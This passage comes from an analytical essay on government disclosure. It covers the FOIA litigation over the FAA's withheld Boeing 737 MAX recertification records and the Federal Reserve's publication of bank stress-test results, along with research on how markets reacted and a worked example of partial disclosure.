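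This does not show that publication caused the increase. The study credited the FAA's outreach, and a US Airways flight had landed in the Hudson River after hitting geese in January 2009, which must have made crews and airports more aware of bird strikes. Parts of the database were also already public, so opening it was a smaller change than the FAA's proposal implied. Reporting might have grown even faster if the rest had stayed secret. But the FAA had predicted that disclosure would do harm, and reporting did not fall afterward.

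The result probably does not extend to every kind of report. A pilot who hits a bird has usually done nothing wrong, but a pilot who reports misreading an instrument may fear for their job. The bird-strike case is a good reason to ask for evidence about each program before granting it secrecy, but it gives little reason to expect that airlines would hand over flight-recorder data without secrecy.

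### The 2020 reform law and later changes

After the two 737 MAX crashes, Congress passed the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020). Much of the new disclosure it requires is from manufacturers to the FAA. Applicants for airliner type certificates must give the agency safety-critical information, a requirement the FAA began to implement through an interim policy in November 2023. The FAA's *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information*, a rule proposed in 2024, would also require manufacturers to keep disclosing such information after certification. These disclosures should help the FAA understand a design, but the requirements do not entitle the public to read them.

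The Act increased secrecy in one respect. It required the FAA to make large manufacturers run safety management systems, which are formal processes for finding and controlling hazards. These systems must include confidential employee reporting. Manufacturers must send the FAA summaries of the reports at least twice a year, but Congress barred the agency from releasing the summaries publicly. In 2024 Congress extended the ban to information submitted for any purpose related to a safety management system, "including a system required by regulation" (section 44735 of the U.S. Code).

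The usual argument for secrecy is weaker for these compulsory systems, because a manufacturer cannot stop running one. It could still write less candid summaries, though, and employees might report less if they expected newspapers to write about them. The ban on disclosure does not apply once the FAA has removed everything likely to identify the source. This can conceal an airline's identity because there are many airlines, but an anonymous report from an American maker of large airliners would almost certainly be about Boeing.

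The FAA's treatment of issue papers has not become more open either. The FAA still lists its 2014 order as active.

The Act's most promising idea for disclosure was a panel to review how manufacturers carried out the certification work that the FAA had delegated to them. Its members included pilots' and engineers' unions, NASA and independent experts. They could inspect unredacted records at the company and the FAA, but those from outside the government had to sign nondisclosure agreements. A company could mark records as proprietary, but if the panel disagreed, a career FAA employee decided. The FAA had to publish the panel's report within five days of receiving it, along with any dissents, and later explain publicly why it rejected any recommendation.

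The panel's February 2024 report on Boeing contained 27 findings and 53 recommendations. It described a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees over safety culture. The report gave the public conclusions from people who had seen records that were not public, some of whom worked for neither Boeing nor its regulator. However, the panel examined Boeing's processes and did not assess whether any particular aircraft met the rules. The Act dissolved the panel once it submitted its report, so no such panel will review the next new airliner unless Congress or the FAA creates one.

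## The withheld Boeing 737 MAX recertification documents

On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed shortly after takeoff from Jakarta, and on March 10, 2019, another crashed after leaving Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor reading triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the aircraft's nose down. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash. Boeing rewrote the software, and on November 18, 2020, the FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again.

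By then FlyersRights, a passenger group, had been suing the agency for eleven months to see the evidence that the fix worked. The group lost in 2021 and again on appeal in 2023. The appeal decision covers questions that could arise for any agency that tests or reviews a company's product, including whether the agency's own comments belong to the company.

### What the FAA disclosed about the fix

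The FAA ordered the changes through an airworthiness directive, which is a public document. On August 3, 2020, it posted a proposed directive, with a 45-day comment period, and a nearly 100-page preliminary summary of its review. Two months later it invited comments on a draft report about pilot training. The FAA rarely discloses this much about how it judged a design.

In the final summary, the FAA (2020) listed seven safety issues and the correction for each. The original MCAS relied on one sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The new software compares two sensors and shuts MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle gets too high, and it must leave the pilot able to control the nose with the control column alone. The FAA also disclosed that the review had found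 a separate problem, an extremely unlikely computer failure that would have required a pilot to react quickly. Boeing added a monitor to detect it.

The FAA said it spent more than 60,000 staff hours on the recertification, including about 50 hours of its own flight and simulator tests and analysis of more than 4,000 hours of testing by Boeing. Most of the test evidence therefore came from Boeing, and anyone checking the FAA's conclusion would have needed the company's documents.

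Several members of Congress asked for the documents. In a published comment, Senators Blumenthal and Markey requested all the data behind the FAA's conclusions and any objections from FAA employees (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2020). DeFazio and Larsen (2020), who chaired the House transportation committee and its aviation subcommittee, asked for the safety assessments, key test data and assumptions about how fast pilots would respond. They noted that Boeing and the FAA had found MCAS compliant even after the first crash, so certifying compliance again would not be enough to reassure passengers.

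The FAA refused to release the documents and gave its reasons in the final directive, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020). It said the Trade Secrets Act barred it from releasing Boeing's proprietary data. It also said the public was entitled to a description of the issues, but that the FAA did not have to let people "reconstruct for themselves the underlying technical analyses". On internal objections, the agency replied that the directive represented its considered position, but did not say whether any employee had objected.

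The FAA's online *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* lists safety analyses, system descriptions and flight-test plans, but FOIA's exemptions apply to everything on the page, and several entries are only letters. In one released letter, *Re-Submittal of Deliverable 2, Certification Plan 23168*, Pasztor (2019) wrote for Boeing that the enclosed information was proprietary and "provided on a confidential basis". Boeing repeated this wording in letter after letter. It also told the FAA to return the data after use and keep no copies, which would have left the agency with nothing to release under FOIA.

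### What came out about the original certification

The public eventually learned much about how the FAA had approved the first version of MCAS. In January 2020 Boeing released more than 100 pages of internal messages, some of which discussed deceiving regulators, according to AVweb's *Boeing Releases MAX Emails*. That September the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its final report and interview transcripts. The senators' comment quotes the report's finding that career officials had documented cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's experts "at the behest of Boeing".

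Judge Tatel's 2023 appeal decision in *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc. v. Federal Aviation Administration* summarizes what Boeing admitted in a January 2021 agreement with prosecutors. Boeing had assured the FAA that MCAS could activate only during an unusual high-speed turn. A Boeing employee then realized that MCAS was triggering at ordinary flight speeds, but the company did not correct what it had told the agency. As a result, pilots' manuals and training materials did not mention MCAS.

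A criminal trial might have revealed more, but prosecutors later settled the case for $1.1 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Denies Bid to Revive Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) reported that victims' families had failed to overturn the settlement.

These disclosures mainly concerned the design of the planes that had crashed. They gave outsiders good reason to distrust another private exchange between Boeing and the FAA, but did little to help them judge whether the new software was safe.

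### The lawsuit

AJOT reported that FlyersRights wanted independent experts to evaluate the 737 MAX fix. The group filed a FOIA request on October 31, 2019, and sued six weeks later. The FAA found 49,000 pages, so the group narrowed its request to the records the agency would rely on in deciding whether to lift the grounding. That left 86 records totaling 9,443 pages.

The trial court had the FAA show the records to Boeing, which objected to releasing information in 76 of them. The FAA's later index covered 108 documents. Judge Kollar-Kotelly (2021), in *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc. et al. v. Federal Aviation Administration*, describes what happened to 102 of them:

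| Treatment | Documents |
| --- | --- |
| Released in full | 5 |
| Released without the names of lower-level Boeing employees | 22 |
| Redacted under Exemption 4, in some cases with names also removed | 38 |
| Withheld in full under Exemption 4, in some cases along with the privacy exemption | 37 |

Neither side disputed that the last group of records the FAA produced was blacked out almost entirely, except for cover memos and transmittal letters.

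Aviation experts told the court in sworn statements that they could not give any view on whether the aircraft was safe without the withheld material. Kollar-Kotelly appreciated FlyersRights' wish to check, but held that the documents' importance to outside scrutiny had "no bearing" on whether FOIA required their release, so FlyersRights would have lost even if the experts were right.

She also rejected the argument that the FAA had to release its safety analyses because it had described them publicly. The agency had published explanations in layman's terms, while the withheld versions contained Boeing's technical data.

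The courts ruled well after the FAA had lifted the grounding, so even an order to release the documents would have come too late to inform that decision. American Airlines planned to resume some flights by late December 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* (2020). Kollar-Kotelly ruled in September 2021, and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided the appeal on June 30, 2023, more than two and a half years after the grounding ended.

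### Promises of transparency

FlyersRights accepted that Boeing customarily kept this information private, but argued that Boeing could no longer expect confidentiality after the promises it and the FAA had made. The FAA's administrator had told a House committee that "transparency, open and honest communication" were among the keys to restoring public trust. Boeing's chief executive had promised "the most open book the world has ever seen on this subject".

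Both sides agreed that a company loses its claim to confidentiality if it hands over documents after the government has explicitly told it that they will become public. The appeals court found that the statements fell far short of this standard because none of them committed the FAA to releasing these documents. The court also interpreted the statements in light of a standing FAA order that forbids employees to release an applicant's proprietary information without written permission.

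In the trial court, the FAA had pointed to other assurances of privacy. Under a 1982 agreement, it needed Boeing's written permission to copy the company's information into certain FAA documents and had to ask for Boeing's response to certain requests for public disclosure. Kollar-Kotelly found that the FAA had given both express and implied assurances, so she did not have to decide whether Exemption 4 always requires an assurance.

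The courts' reading of the promises seems reasonable, because "transparency" could have meant publishing a summary, which the FAA did. But passengers had no way to make the promise more specific, while Boeing could rely on a written order and an agreement nearly 40 years old. To make a promise of openness enforceable, an agency would have to specify, before a company submits its documents, which ones it will publish.

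### The FAA's comments on Boeing's work

Four of the disputed documents contained FAA comments. The agency withheld two in full, totaling 79 pages of charts that its staff and Boeing had created together. It released the other two, totaling eight pages, with redactions. FlyersRights argued that the FAA's own comments were not "obtained from a person", as Exemption 4 requires, because Boeing could not have supplied them.

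The appeals court agreed that the FAA had not obtained its own comments from Boeing. But it followed a 1979 decision that let an agency redact a report by its own staff because the report would have disclosed a company's data. The court accepted an FAA official's sworn statement that the comments would likewise reveal proprietary information from Boeing.

FlyersRights proposed a narrower rule based on two trial court opinions. An agency could withhold its own writing that repeated, slightly modified or summarized a company's submission, but not writing that analyzed or substantially reworked it. The court found no basis for this distinction in the statute. The test is whether a reader could learn the company's confidential information from the agency's text, however much analysis the agency has added.

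This is compatible with the *Bloomberg* decision on the Federal Reserve's emergency loans, because the FAA's comments apparently included details Boeing had supplied. The D.C. Circuit also said that an agency can sometimes disclose its analysis without revealing the underlying information, in which case Exemption 4 does not apply. An agency must adequately explain why it cannot release something it wrote.

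A letter released with Pasztor's correspondence is an example of a regulator's comment that can be published. On May 10, 2019, the FAA told Boeing that MCAS, considered on its own, was by design neither "predictable" nor "unambiguous", although FAA rules require cockpit equipment to be both. It asked for more pilot evaluations, with three airline crews, and rejected Boeing's view that the effect on crew workload was a minor change. A reader learns what worried the FAA without seeing any code or test data. The FAA put its detailed comments in an enclosure.

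Under the ruling, an agency's comments are easier to withhold when they contain more of a company's evidence. Reviewers who engage closely with that evidence will include more of it in their comments, so they can make less of their reasoning public than superficial reviewers do. The FAA's public memos on equivalent safety avoid this problem, but the ruling doesn't require agencies to write such memos for their other findings.

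### Secret law and redactions

FlyersRights also argued that Boeing's means of compliance had become part of the FAA's binding law, and that agencies may not regulate under "secret law". The court disagreed because those means of compliance applied only to the 737 MAX. No court had yet held that the secret-law doctrine could override Exemption 4, and this court did not decide whether it could. A means of compliance that the FAA had privately committed to accept from every manufacturer would make a better test case.

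Finally, FlyersRights argued that the FAA could have removed Boeing's secrets and released more of the rest. Courts presume that an agency has released whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. A requester needs some evidence to overcome that presumption, which is difficult to find without seeing the documents. FlyersRights offered none, and the court thought the FAA had justified its redactions even without the presumption.

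The FAA had sworn that further editing would leave only sentence fragments that were meaningless without the surrounding material. A Boeing paralegal objected even to releasing tables of contents, calling them a "roadmap" to how the company obtains certification. The FAA had not accepted every objection. When its staff disagreed with one, Boeing withdrew it and the agency released the passage. The court also took the partial release of two of the comment documents as a sign that the FAA could distinguish its own views from Boeing's information.

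The decision does not discuss the 2016 rule that an agency must foresee harm from disclosure before withholding a record, and none of the group's four arguments relied on it. The FAA did agree with Boeing that release would hurt the company's competitive position. A future requester could argue more forcefully about how much harm releasing a particular passage would do, though the Trade Secrets Act might still prevent its release.

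### Whether the summary was enough

The FAA's best defense is that people could comment usefully on what it had published. It received about 230 submissions on the proposed directive, many of them highly technical. Thirty addressed whether two sensors were enough. Some commenters wanted a third sensor so that the system could identify a faulty one and keep working. The FAA replied that the aircraft could fly and land safely with MCAS off, so MCAS did not need to keep working after a sensor failure.

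Commenters could question the logic of the fix much more easily than the evidence for it. The FAA's claim that the aircraft is safe without MCAS relied on analysis, simulations and flight tests. One of Boeing's released letters forwarded a test pilot's report called "737 MAX MCAS Inoperative Evaluation", which an outside expert would want to read. The FAA changed little in response to the comments and its joint evaluation with foreign regulators, mainly the wording of two pilot checklists.

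Experts outside Boeing and the FAA team responsible for the aircraft did review the withheld evidence. A technical board that included experts from the Air Force and NASA reviewed the changes, and the FAA resolved every problem that the board said had to be fixed before the aircraft could return. According to the FAA, foreign aviation authorities also reviewed the same Boeing data and made their own findings. These reviews were probably a better check than most members of the public could have provided, but passengers still had to trust regulators, which was harder after the first certification.

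The FAA also warned that disclosure would have a "chilling effect" on what manufacturers tell it, much as it had argued about voluntary safety reports. It said manufacturers might respond slowly when it urgently needed data about a danger. The FAA gave no evidence for either claim in the directive, and the argument is weaker for recertification because Boeing had to satisfy the FAA to get the grounding lifted.

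Boeing misled the FAA about the original MCAS even though the agency had long kept the company's submissions private, so confidentiality does not guarantee candor. It may have made Boeing's later submissions more complete, but the crashes, the criminal investigation and the FAA's closer attention may also have done so, and there is no way to separate these effects.

### After the ruling

FlyersRights planned to appeal to the Supreme Court, according to Fierce Electronics, but the D.C. Circuit's decision appears to stand. Before the argument, FlyersRights' *Boeing 737 MAX Documents FOIA Oral Argument on Thursday April 20* warned that the outcome would apply to every agency that relies on Exemption 4. The decision binds only the federal trial court in Washington and later panels of the same appeals court, but it carries weight for agencies everywhere because anyone can bring a FOIA case in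 Washington.

The FAA has continued to withhold Boeing's records. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, and Boeing later gave the FAA a plan to improve its quality control. FlyersRights says that when it requested the plan, the FAA provided only a summary already on Boeing's website. The agency withheld more than 100 pages in full and redacted 99% of three others. FlyersRights filed an administrative appeal in November 2024.

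FlyersRights had done better in the same appeals court in 2017, in a case that DeFazio and Larsen cited in their letter. It had petitioned the FAA to regulate the size of airline seats because cramped cabins might slow an evacuation. The FAA refused, relying on tests that it would not release even in redacted form or show to the court under seal. The court held that the agency had not adequately justified its refusal to regulate. The FAA had to support that decision with evidence a court could examine, whereas in the FOIA case it only had to show that the records were confidential. A challenge like the one in 2017 requires a decision that a court can review, and a body that tests a product without approving or rejecting it may never make one.

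## Publishing each bank's stress-test result

The FAA withheld the 737 MAX evidence because it counted as Boeing's private information. American bank supervisors keep their examination findings secret because they regard the findings as their own property, and they forbid even the bank to publish them. Yet the Federal Reserve, which is one of these supervisors, publishes an estimate every year of how much each large bank would lose in a severe recession, and it names the banks.

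### Confidential supervisory information

Examiners from the Fed and other agencies monitor large banks all year. They give each bank a CAMELS rating from 1 (best) to 5. The name stands for the six things they assess: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The rating goes only to the bank's top management, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Should regulators reveal information about banks* (2014). Ratings, examination reports and supervisors' warnings are all confidential supervisory information, which neither the bank nor its supervisor may normally publish. FOIA separately exempts bank examination reports (Exemption 8), so a supervisor can refuse a request without showing that a document contains commercial secrets.

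A bank needs its supervisor's permission to advertise a good rating or publicly dispute a bad one. This is stricter than the FDA's old rule on rejection letters, which let companies publish the letters they received.

Supervisors' main argument for secrecy is that it makes bankers more candid with examiners. *The costs and benefits of bank supervisory disclosure* says that publishing routine exam results could make it harder to collect information. Examiners would still see a bank's records, but managers might stop mentioning worries that the records do not yet show. The FAA made much the same argument about voluntary safety reports.

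But secrecy may not be enough to make banks candid. *Disclosure of Stress Test Results* (Berlin, 2015) models a supervisor whose findings are secret but whose actions investors can see. If the supervisor always acts on what a bank admits, the bank has a reason to admit less. In this model, the supervisor has to be lenient with banks to get truthful answers, and investors account for this expected leniency when they price the banks' uninsured debt.

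The other argument for secrecy is the risk of a run. Depositors who read that their bank has a rating of 4 may withdraw their money, and enough withdrawals can cause a bank to fail when it would otherwise have recovered. Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests* gives an example from 1932, when a federal agency was lending to distressed banks. Congress ordered the agency to name its borrowers and quickly released the list. Banks became reluctant to borrow because doing so made them look weak, and an even bigger wave of runs followed.

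Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Bank Regulation and Supervision Can Weaken Financial Stability* (2024) argues that outsiders might have raised the alarm if they had known more about the bank's position, and that disclosure should cover supervisors' concerns. The Fed later acknowledged that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Publishing those warnings could have started the run earlier, but it could also have pushed the bank to fix its problems while it still had time.

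### The 2009 test

In early 2009 investors could not tell which large banks would survive the financial crisis. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Fed, said in his speech *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Bernanke, 2009) that investors expected heavy losses and were unusually unsure how heavy they would be. The government had already guaranteed banks' debts and invested in many banks, but this did not show which ones were sound.

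Supervisors therefore tested all 19 US-owned bank holding companies with more than $100 billion in assets, which together held two-thirds of the banking system's assets. More than 150 examiners and analysts worked on the test for ten weeks:

1. Each bank estimated its losses and revenue for 2009 and 2010 in two scenarios. One followed the consensus forecast, and the other was a deeper and longer recession.
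2. Supervisors gave the banks a typical range of loss rates for each kind of loan, such as 18% to 20% for credit cards in the deeper recession. A bank that wanted to use a different rate had to provide evidence for it.
3. Examiners challenged the banks' estimates, compared them with each other and checked them against the supervisors' own models.
4. Supervisors calculated how much capital each bank would have left at the end of 2010. They wanted Tier 1 capital, a broad measure of a bank's cushion against losses, to be at least 6% of the bank's assets, weighted by risk. They also wanted common equity, the part of that cushion that absorbs losses first, to be at least 4%.

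Two weeks before the results came out, officials had still not decided how much to publish. On April 24 they released the method and privately gave each bank its results, asking it not to disclose them. In *Should bank stress test results be public*, Hennessey (2009), a former White House economic adviser, favored publication. He saw a small chance that it would cause a panic and a much larger chance that it would leave markets somewhat better informed. He also doubted that officials could keep the results secret for long.

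The supervisors published the results on May 7, 2009, after the stock market closed. The Federal Reserve's report, *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), described publishing them as an unusual departure from the standard practice of keeping examination information confidential. The supervisors believed that clear findings would help the test reduce uncertainty and restore confidence. A single total for all 19 banks could hardly have done this, because lenders could not have used it to tell which banks to trust.

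The report estimated that the 19 banks would lose about $600 billion in the deeper recession. They would lose 9.1% of their loans over two years, more than American banks had lost in the worst years of the 1930s. Nine banks had enough capital to get through this. The other ten did not:

| Bank | Shortfall at end of 2008 ($ billion) | Still to raise in May 2009 ($ billion) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bank of America | 46.5 | 33.9 |
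| Wells Fargo | 17.3 | 13.7 |
| GMAC | 6.7 | 11.5 |
| Citigroup | 92.6 | 5.5 |
| Regions | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| SunTrust | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| KeyCorp | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Morgan Stanley | 8.3 | 1.8 |
| Fifth Third | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| PNC | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| Total | 185.0 | 74.6 |

The banks' total shortfall fell from $185 billion to $74.6 billion because several banks had already sold businesses or restructured their capital, and many had earned more than expected in early 2009. Citigroup's shortfall fell the most, after the bank offered to exchange preferred shares for common ones.

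For each bank, the supervisors also published their own estimates of losses by type of loan and of the revenue available to absorb them. The CAMELS ratings and the loan files stayed secret.

The ten banks had a month to write a plan and six months to carry it out. The Treasury promised to provide the capital if private investors would not. By November the ten banks had added more than $77 billion of common equity, according to the Federal Reserve (2009). Only GMAC, later renamed Ally Financial, used the Treasury's offer (Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner, 2015, *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*).

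### How publication became routine

In 2011 the Fed reviewed the large banks' capital plans but described the exercise only in general terms and did not name the banks whose plans it rejected. Some of those banks announced the rejection themselves. The Fed resumed publishing results for each bank in 2012, and in 2013 it began naming the banks whose plans it rejected and briefly explaining why.

By then the Fed had less choice, because the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires it to test large banks and publish the results. The first results under the Act came out in March 2013. To stop publishing them, officials would have to break the law or get Congress to change it, whereas the FDA could pause publication of its rejection letters without doing either. But Congress left regulators to decide how much detail to disclose, according to Chicago Booth's *Bank stress tests how much do we need to know*.

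A law firm's note on the CLS Blue Sky Blog describes how the use of the results has changed. The Fed used to reject a bank's capital plan if the bank did badly in the test or planned poorly. It largely dropped objections to the quality of banks' planning in 2019, and in 2020 it replaced the remaining pass-or-fail test with the stress capital buffer. This is extra capital that a bank must hold, which the Fed calculates in three steps:

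1. Take the bank's capital ratio at the start of the test and subtract the lowest ratio it reaches in the hypothetical recession.
2. Add a year of planned dividends, expressed as a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets.
3. If the answer is less than 2.5%, use 2.5%.

Suppose a bank's capital ratio starts at 12% and falls to 9% in the stress test, and the bank plans dividends worth 0.5%. Its buffer is the 3-point fall plus the dividends, or 3.5%. Added to the ordinary minimum of 4.5%, this means the bank must hold 8% to avoid limits on its dividends. So a published result normally gives investors both an opinion about the bank and the main reason for a requirement it must meet.

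### The 2026 results for each bank

The Federal Reserve (2026) published the latest results, covering 32 banks, on June 24. The test scenario was a global recession in which American unemployment reached 10%, house prices fell by 30% and commercial property prices fell by 39%. In this scenario, the banks lost $708 billion in total and their combined capital ratio fell from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%. Every bank stayed above the 4.5% minimum.

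In the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026), a reader can look up each bank's capital, income and losses. These are some of the figures for three very different banks:

| | First Citizens | JPMorgan Chase | Synchrony |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital ratio at the start | 11.2% | 14.6% | 12.6% |
| Lowest capital ratio | 6.7% | 12.6% | 12.5% |
| Capital ratio after nine quarters | 6.7% | 15.0% | 18.4% |
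| Revenue minus expenses | $6.5 billion | $118.6 billion | $25.5 billion |
| Money set aside for bad loans | $14.5 billion | $95.0 billion | $16.7 billion |
| Profit or loss before tax | −$8.2 billion | −$0.3 billion | $8.8 billion |
| Share of loans lost | 8.6% | 6.7% | 20.7% |

Synchrony, which mostly lends through credit cards, has the highest loan loss rate of all 32 banks, but its capital hardly falls because it earns a lot from its customers. First Citizens loses a much smaller share of its loans but ends with the lowest capital ratio of any bank. A reader who saw only the loss rates would wrongly think Synchrony ended with less capital relative to its size than First Citizens, which is a good reason to publish several figures with the headline result.

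Some of the figures are still hard to interpret. Morgan Stanley's projected loss rate on commercial and industrial loans is 48.5%, compared with 9% for all the banks together. The Fed explains that loss rates depend on the characteristics of the loans, but it does not publish the loan data an outsider would need to check Morgan Stanley's rate.

The 2026 results did not change any bank's capital requirement because the Fed froze the buffers until 2027, when it plans to use models that take account of public comments. Risk.net's *DFAST 2026* (2026) calculated that without the freeze, 16 banks would have had lower buffers and First Citizens would have had a higher one.

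### European tests and Dexia

The European Banking Authority coordinates stress tests across the EU, normally every two years, and publishes detailed results for each bank. Its 2025 test covered 64 banks. The tests have no pass mark, but supervisors use the results when they decide how much capital each bank should hold. The European Central Bank tests a further group of mostly smaller banks and has published their results as ranges instead of exact figures.

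An earlier European test is the standard example of how a published result can falsely reassure. In July 2011 the authority published results for 90 banks. The pass mark was a capital ratio of 5%, and Dexia, a Franco-Belgian lender, finished the hypothetical recession with 10.4%. In October it could no longer get enough short-term funding, and the Belgian, French and Luxembourg governments had to rescue it and break it up.

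The test had measured whether banks had enough capital, not whether they could keep borrowing from week to week, and its scenario did not include a government defaulting on its debt. Dexia was vulnerable to both risks. The authority had published a lot of data, including each bank's holdings of government bonds, so analysts could try harsher assumptions themselves. But many people remember only whether a bank passed. The American test had similar gaps, and Bernanke acknowledged in 2009 that it did not cover liquidity risk.

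### How markets reacted in 2009

Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, asked whether the 2009 test gave investors new information. They studied 18 of the 19 banks, leaving out GMAC because it had no publicly traded shares. They used pre-crisis data to estimate how each bank's share price normally moved with an index of financial companies. They then measured how far each price departed from this pattern in the three days around each of four events.

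| Event in 2009 | Banks with a shortfall | Banks without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government announces the test (February 9–11) | −1.2% | −1.3% |
| Government explains how it will use the results (February 23–25) | +24.6% | +1.9% |
| Supervisors publish the method (April 23–27) | −3.9% | +3.2% |
| Supervisors publish the results (May 6–8) | +12.8% | +3.1% |

Shares of the banks with shortfalls jumped in February, more than two months before the Fed named those banks. The researchers concluded that investors had already largely worked out which banks they were.

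They did find that investors learned something from the size of each shortfall. These banks' shares rose on average in May, probably because the total shortfall was smaller than the $100 billion to $200 billion analysts expected. But among banks for which investors had similar expectations, returns were about 1.1 percentage points lower for each additional percentage point of shortfall relative to assets.

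This second result is fragile. Nobody had recorded what investors expected for each bank, so the researchers inferred it from how far the bank's shares had jumped in February. Without that step, the size of the shortfall was not significantly related to the return. The sample of eighteen banks is also small. *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, 2014), the later journal version, kept the same conclusions.

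Investors reacted most strongly to the February explanation, which contained no findings about any bank. That week the Treasury set out the terms on which it would provide capital, and Bernanke told Congress he saw no reason to nationalize banks on the basis of the test. The cost of insuring the weaker banks' debt against default also fell, which suggests that lenders as well as shareholders were relieved. A large share of the credit that the 2009 disclosures get for ending the panic should therefore go to the promise of support that came first.

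### Market reactions to later tests

Flannery and colleagues studied nine dates between 2009 and 2015 on which the Fed published stress-test information. They thought earlier studies had used the wrong measure, the average change in share prices. If good news raises one bank's shares by 3% and bad news lowers another's by 3%, the average change is zero, even though investors learned something about both. The researchers therefore also measured the size of each movement regardless of direction.

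By this measure, the tested banks' shares moved by an average of 2.75% after allowing for wider market movements. On all nine dates the movements were larger than in the period before publication, and on seven the difference was significant. Trading volume showed the same pattern. Reactions were stronger for banks with more debt or riskier businesses, where one would expect outside information to be most useful.

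Shares in large banks that the Fed had not tested also moved, by an average of 2.38%. They moved more at banks whose shares usually moved with those of the tested banks, so investors seem to have learned about the whole industry as well as individual firms.

Share prices can also react because a result affects how much a bank may pay its shareholders, which has little to do with whether the bank is safe. Guerrieri and Modugno (2021) compared how the prices of different kinds of asset reacted to separate these effects, and found that investors valued the results for what they indicated about both future payouts and the banks' resilience.

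Other researchers had argued in 2015 that the results were becoming less informative over time. Flannery and colleagues found that investors' reactions were largest in 2009, but did not find that they had since disappeared. But in the market for insurance against bank default, the reaction was significant only in 2009. The later tests seem to have changed investors' views of a bank's value more than their views of whether it would survive.

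### When disclosure can do harm

Goldstein and Sapra (2013), in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed*, support disclosure because it promotes financial stability. It helps investors to discipline banks, and it also disciplines supervisors, since outsiders can judge whether a test was credible and whether the supervisor acted on it. But they identify four ways in which detailed results for individual banks can do harm. Flannery and colleagues looked for signs of three of them:

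- **Less sharing of risk.** Banks lend to each other partly as insurance against bad luck, and this works only while nobody knows which of them will be unlucky. Flannery and colleagues found no sign that tested banks reduced their lending to or borrowing from other banks.
- **Worse decisions by managers.** A bank may choose loans that look good in the test over loans that are better for its business. The researchers found no significant shift in the kinds of loans that tested banks made, but they could not see changes within each broad category.
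- **Less private research.** Investors may stop studying banks if the Fed does it for them, and share prices would then tell supervisors less. In fact, the banks in the 2009 test gained about four more analysts each than other large banks did, and forecasts of their earnings did not get noticeably worse.
- **Runs.** Investors may overreact to a public result because each of them expects the others to react. The study could not say much about this, because after 2009 nearly all its data came from fairly calm years in which few banks did badly.

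Economists call the first of these harms the Hirshleifer effect. Homeowners would all gladly buy fire insurance before anyone knows whose house will burn down, but none of them can buy it once everyone knows. *Stress tests and information disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018) models a regulator that faces this problem with banks. In the model, disclosure can destroy banks' opportunities to share risk, but sometimes banks can't share risk without some disclosure. Depending on the conditions, the best policy may be to reveal everything, nothing or only which banks are above some cutoff. An earlier version of the paper found that it was best to disclose nothing in normal times and only part of the information in bad times.

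### An example with ten banks

Suppose there are ten banks. Six have assets worth 1.2, and four have assets worth 0.5. Each bank must sell its assets for at least 1 to pay its debts, or it fails. The regulator knows what each bank's assets are worth, but the investors and the banks don't. Investors know how many banks of each kind there are, and they will pay the expected value of a bank's assets given what the regulator has told them.

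| What the regulator publishes | What investors pay | Banks that survive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | (6 × 1.2 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.92 for every bank | 0 |
| Each bank's value | 1.2 for good banks, 0.5 for weak ones | 6 |
| A "pass" for the six good banks and two weak ones | (6 × 1.2 + 2 × 0.5) ÷ 8 = 1.025 for banks that pass | 8 |

Two more banks survive under the vague result than under the exact one. Each good bank has 0.2 more than it needs, and when the regulator gives two weak banks the same "pass", some of this surplus supports them. If the regulator also passed a third weak bank, the average would fall to 0.97, which is too low, and all nine would fail.

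The investors in this example know that two of the eight banks are weak, but not which two, and they pay a fair price on average, so they are not being deceived. The banks would also agree to the policy before the test, since it raises each bank's chance of surviving from 60% to 80%.

The theory implies that a regulator should not publish each bank's result in normal times. If the example instead has eight good banks and two weak ones, the average with no disclosure is 1.06 and all ten survive. Publishing each bank's value would cause two failures and prevent none. The finance researcher Pierre Chaigneau and his colleagues also concluded that a regulator should withhold information about individual banks in good times but, in a crisis, reveal which banks are good and which are bad, according to the Smith School of Business' *Stress tests when is full disclosure too much information*. The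 Fed publishes results every year, contrary to both theories' advice for good times, but Flannery and colleagues found none of the harms they could test for.

Several assumptions produce the result for the vague "pass", and some of them are doubtful:

- **Banks do not know their own quality.** If the good banks knew and could prove it, each would show investors that it was worth 1.2. The two weak banks would be left with a price of 0.5, and the "pass" would be worthless to them.
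- **Investors have no other information.** In 2009 they had already largely identified the banks with shortfalls. Investors who can recognize the weak banks will not pay 1.025 for them, whatever the regulator publishes.
- **The regulator keeps to its rule.** Once investors trust a "pass", the regulator will want to save one more bank by quietly passing a third weak one. If investors suspect this, they will pay less than 1 for every bank that passes. Publishing exact figures makes this kind of cheating easier to detect.
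- **Saving a weak bank is good.** This is plausible in a panic, when one failure can cause others. It is less plausible if the weak bank will use the time to make more bad loans, or if bankers take more risks because they expect the regulator to cover for them.
- **Survival depends on a single threshold.** If a price of 0.97 left a bank damaged but alive, it would matter much less which side of 1 the average fell on.

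The assumption about what investors know seems weakest for large banks, which analysts study closely. It would be more realistic for small banks that few outsiders follow.

### Public capital as a backstop

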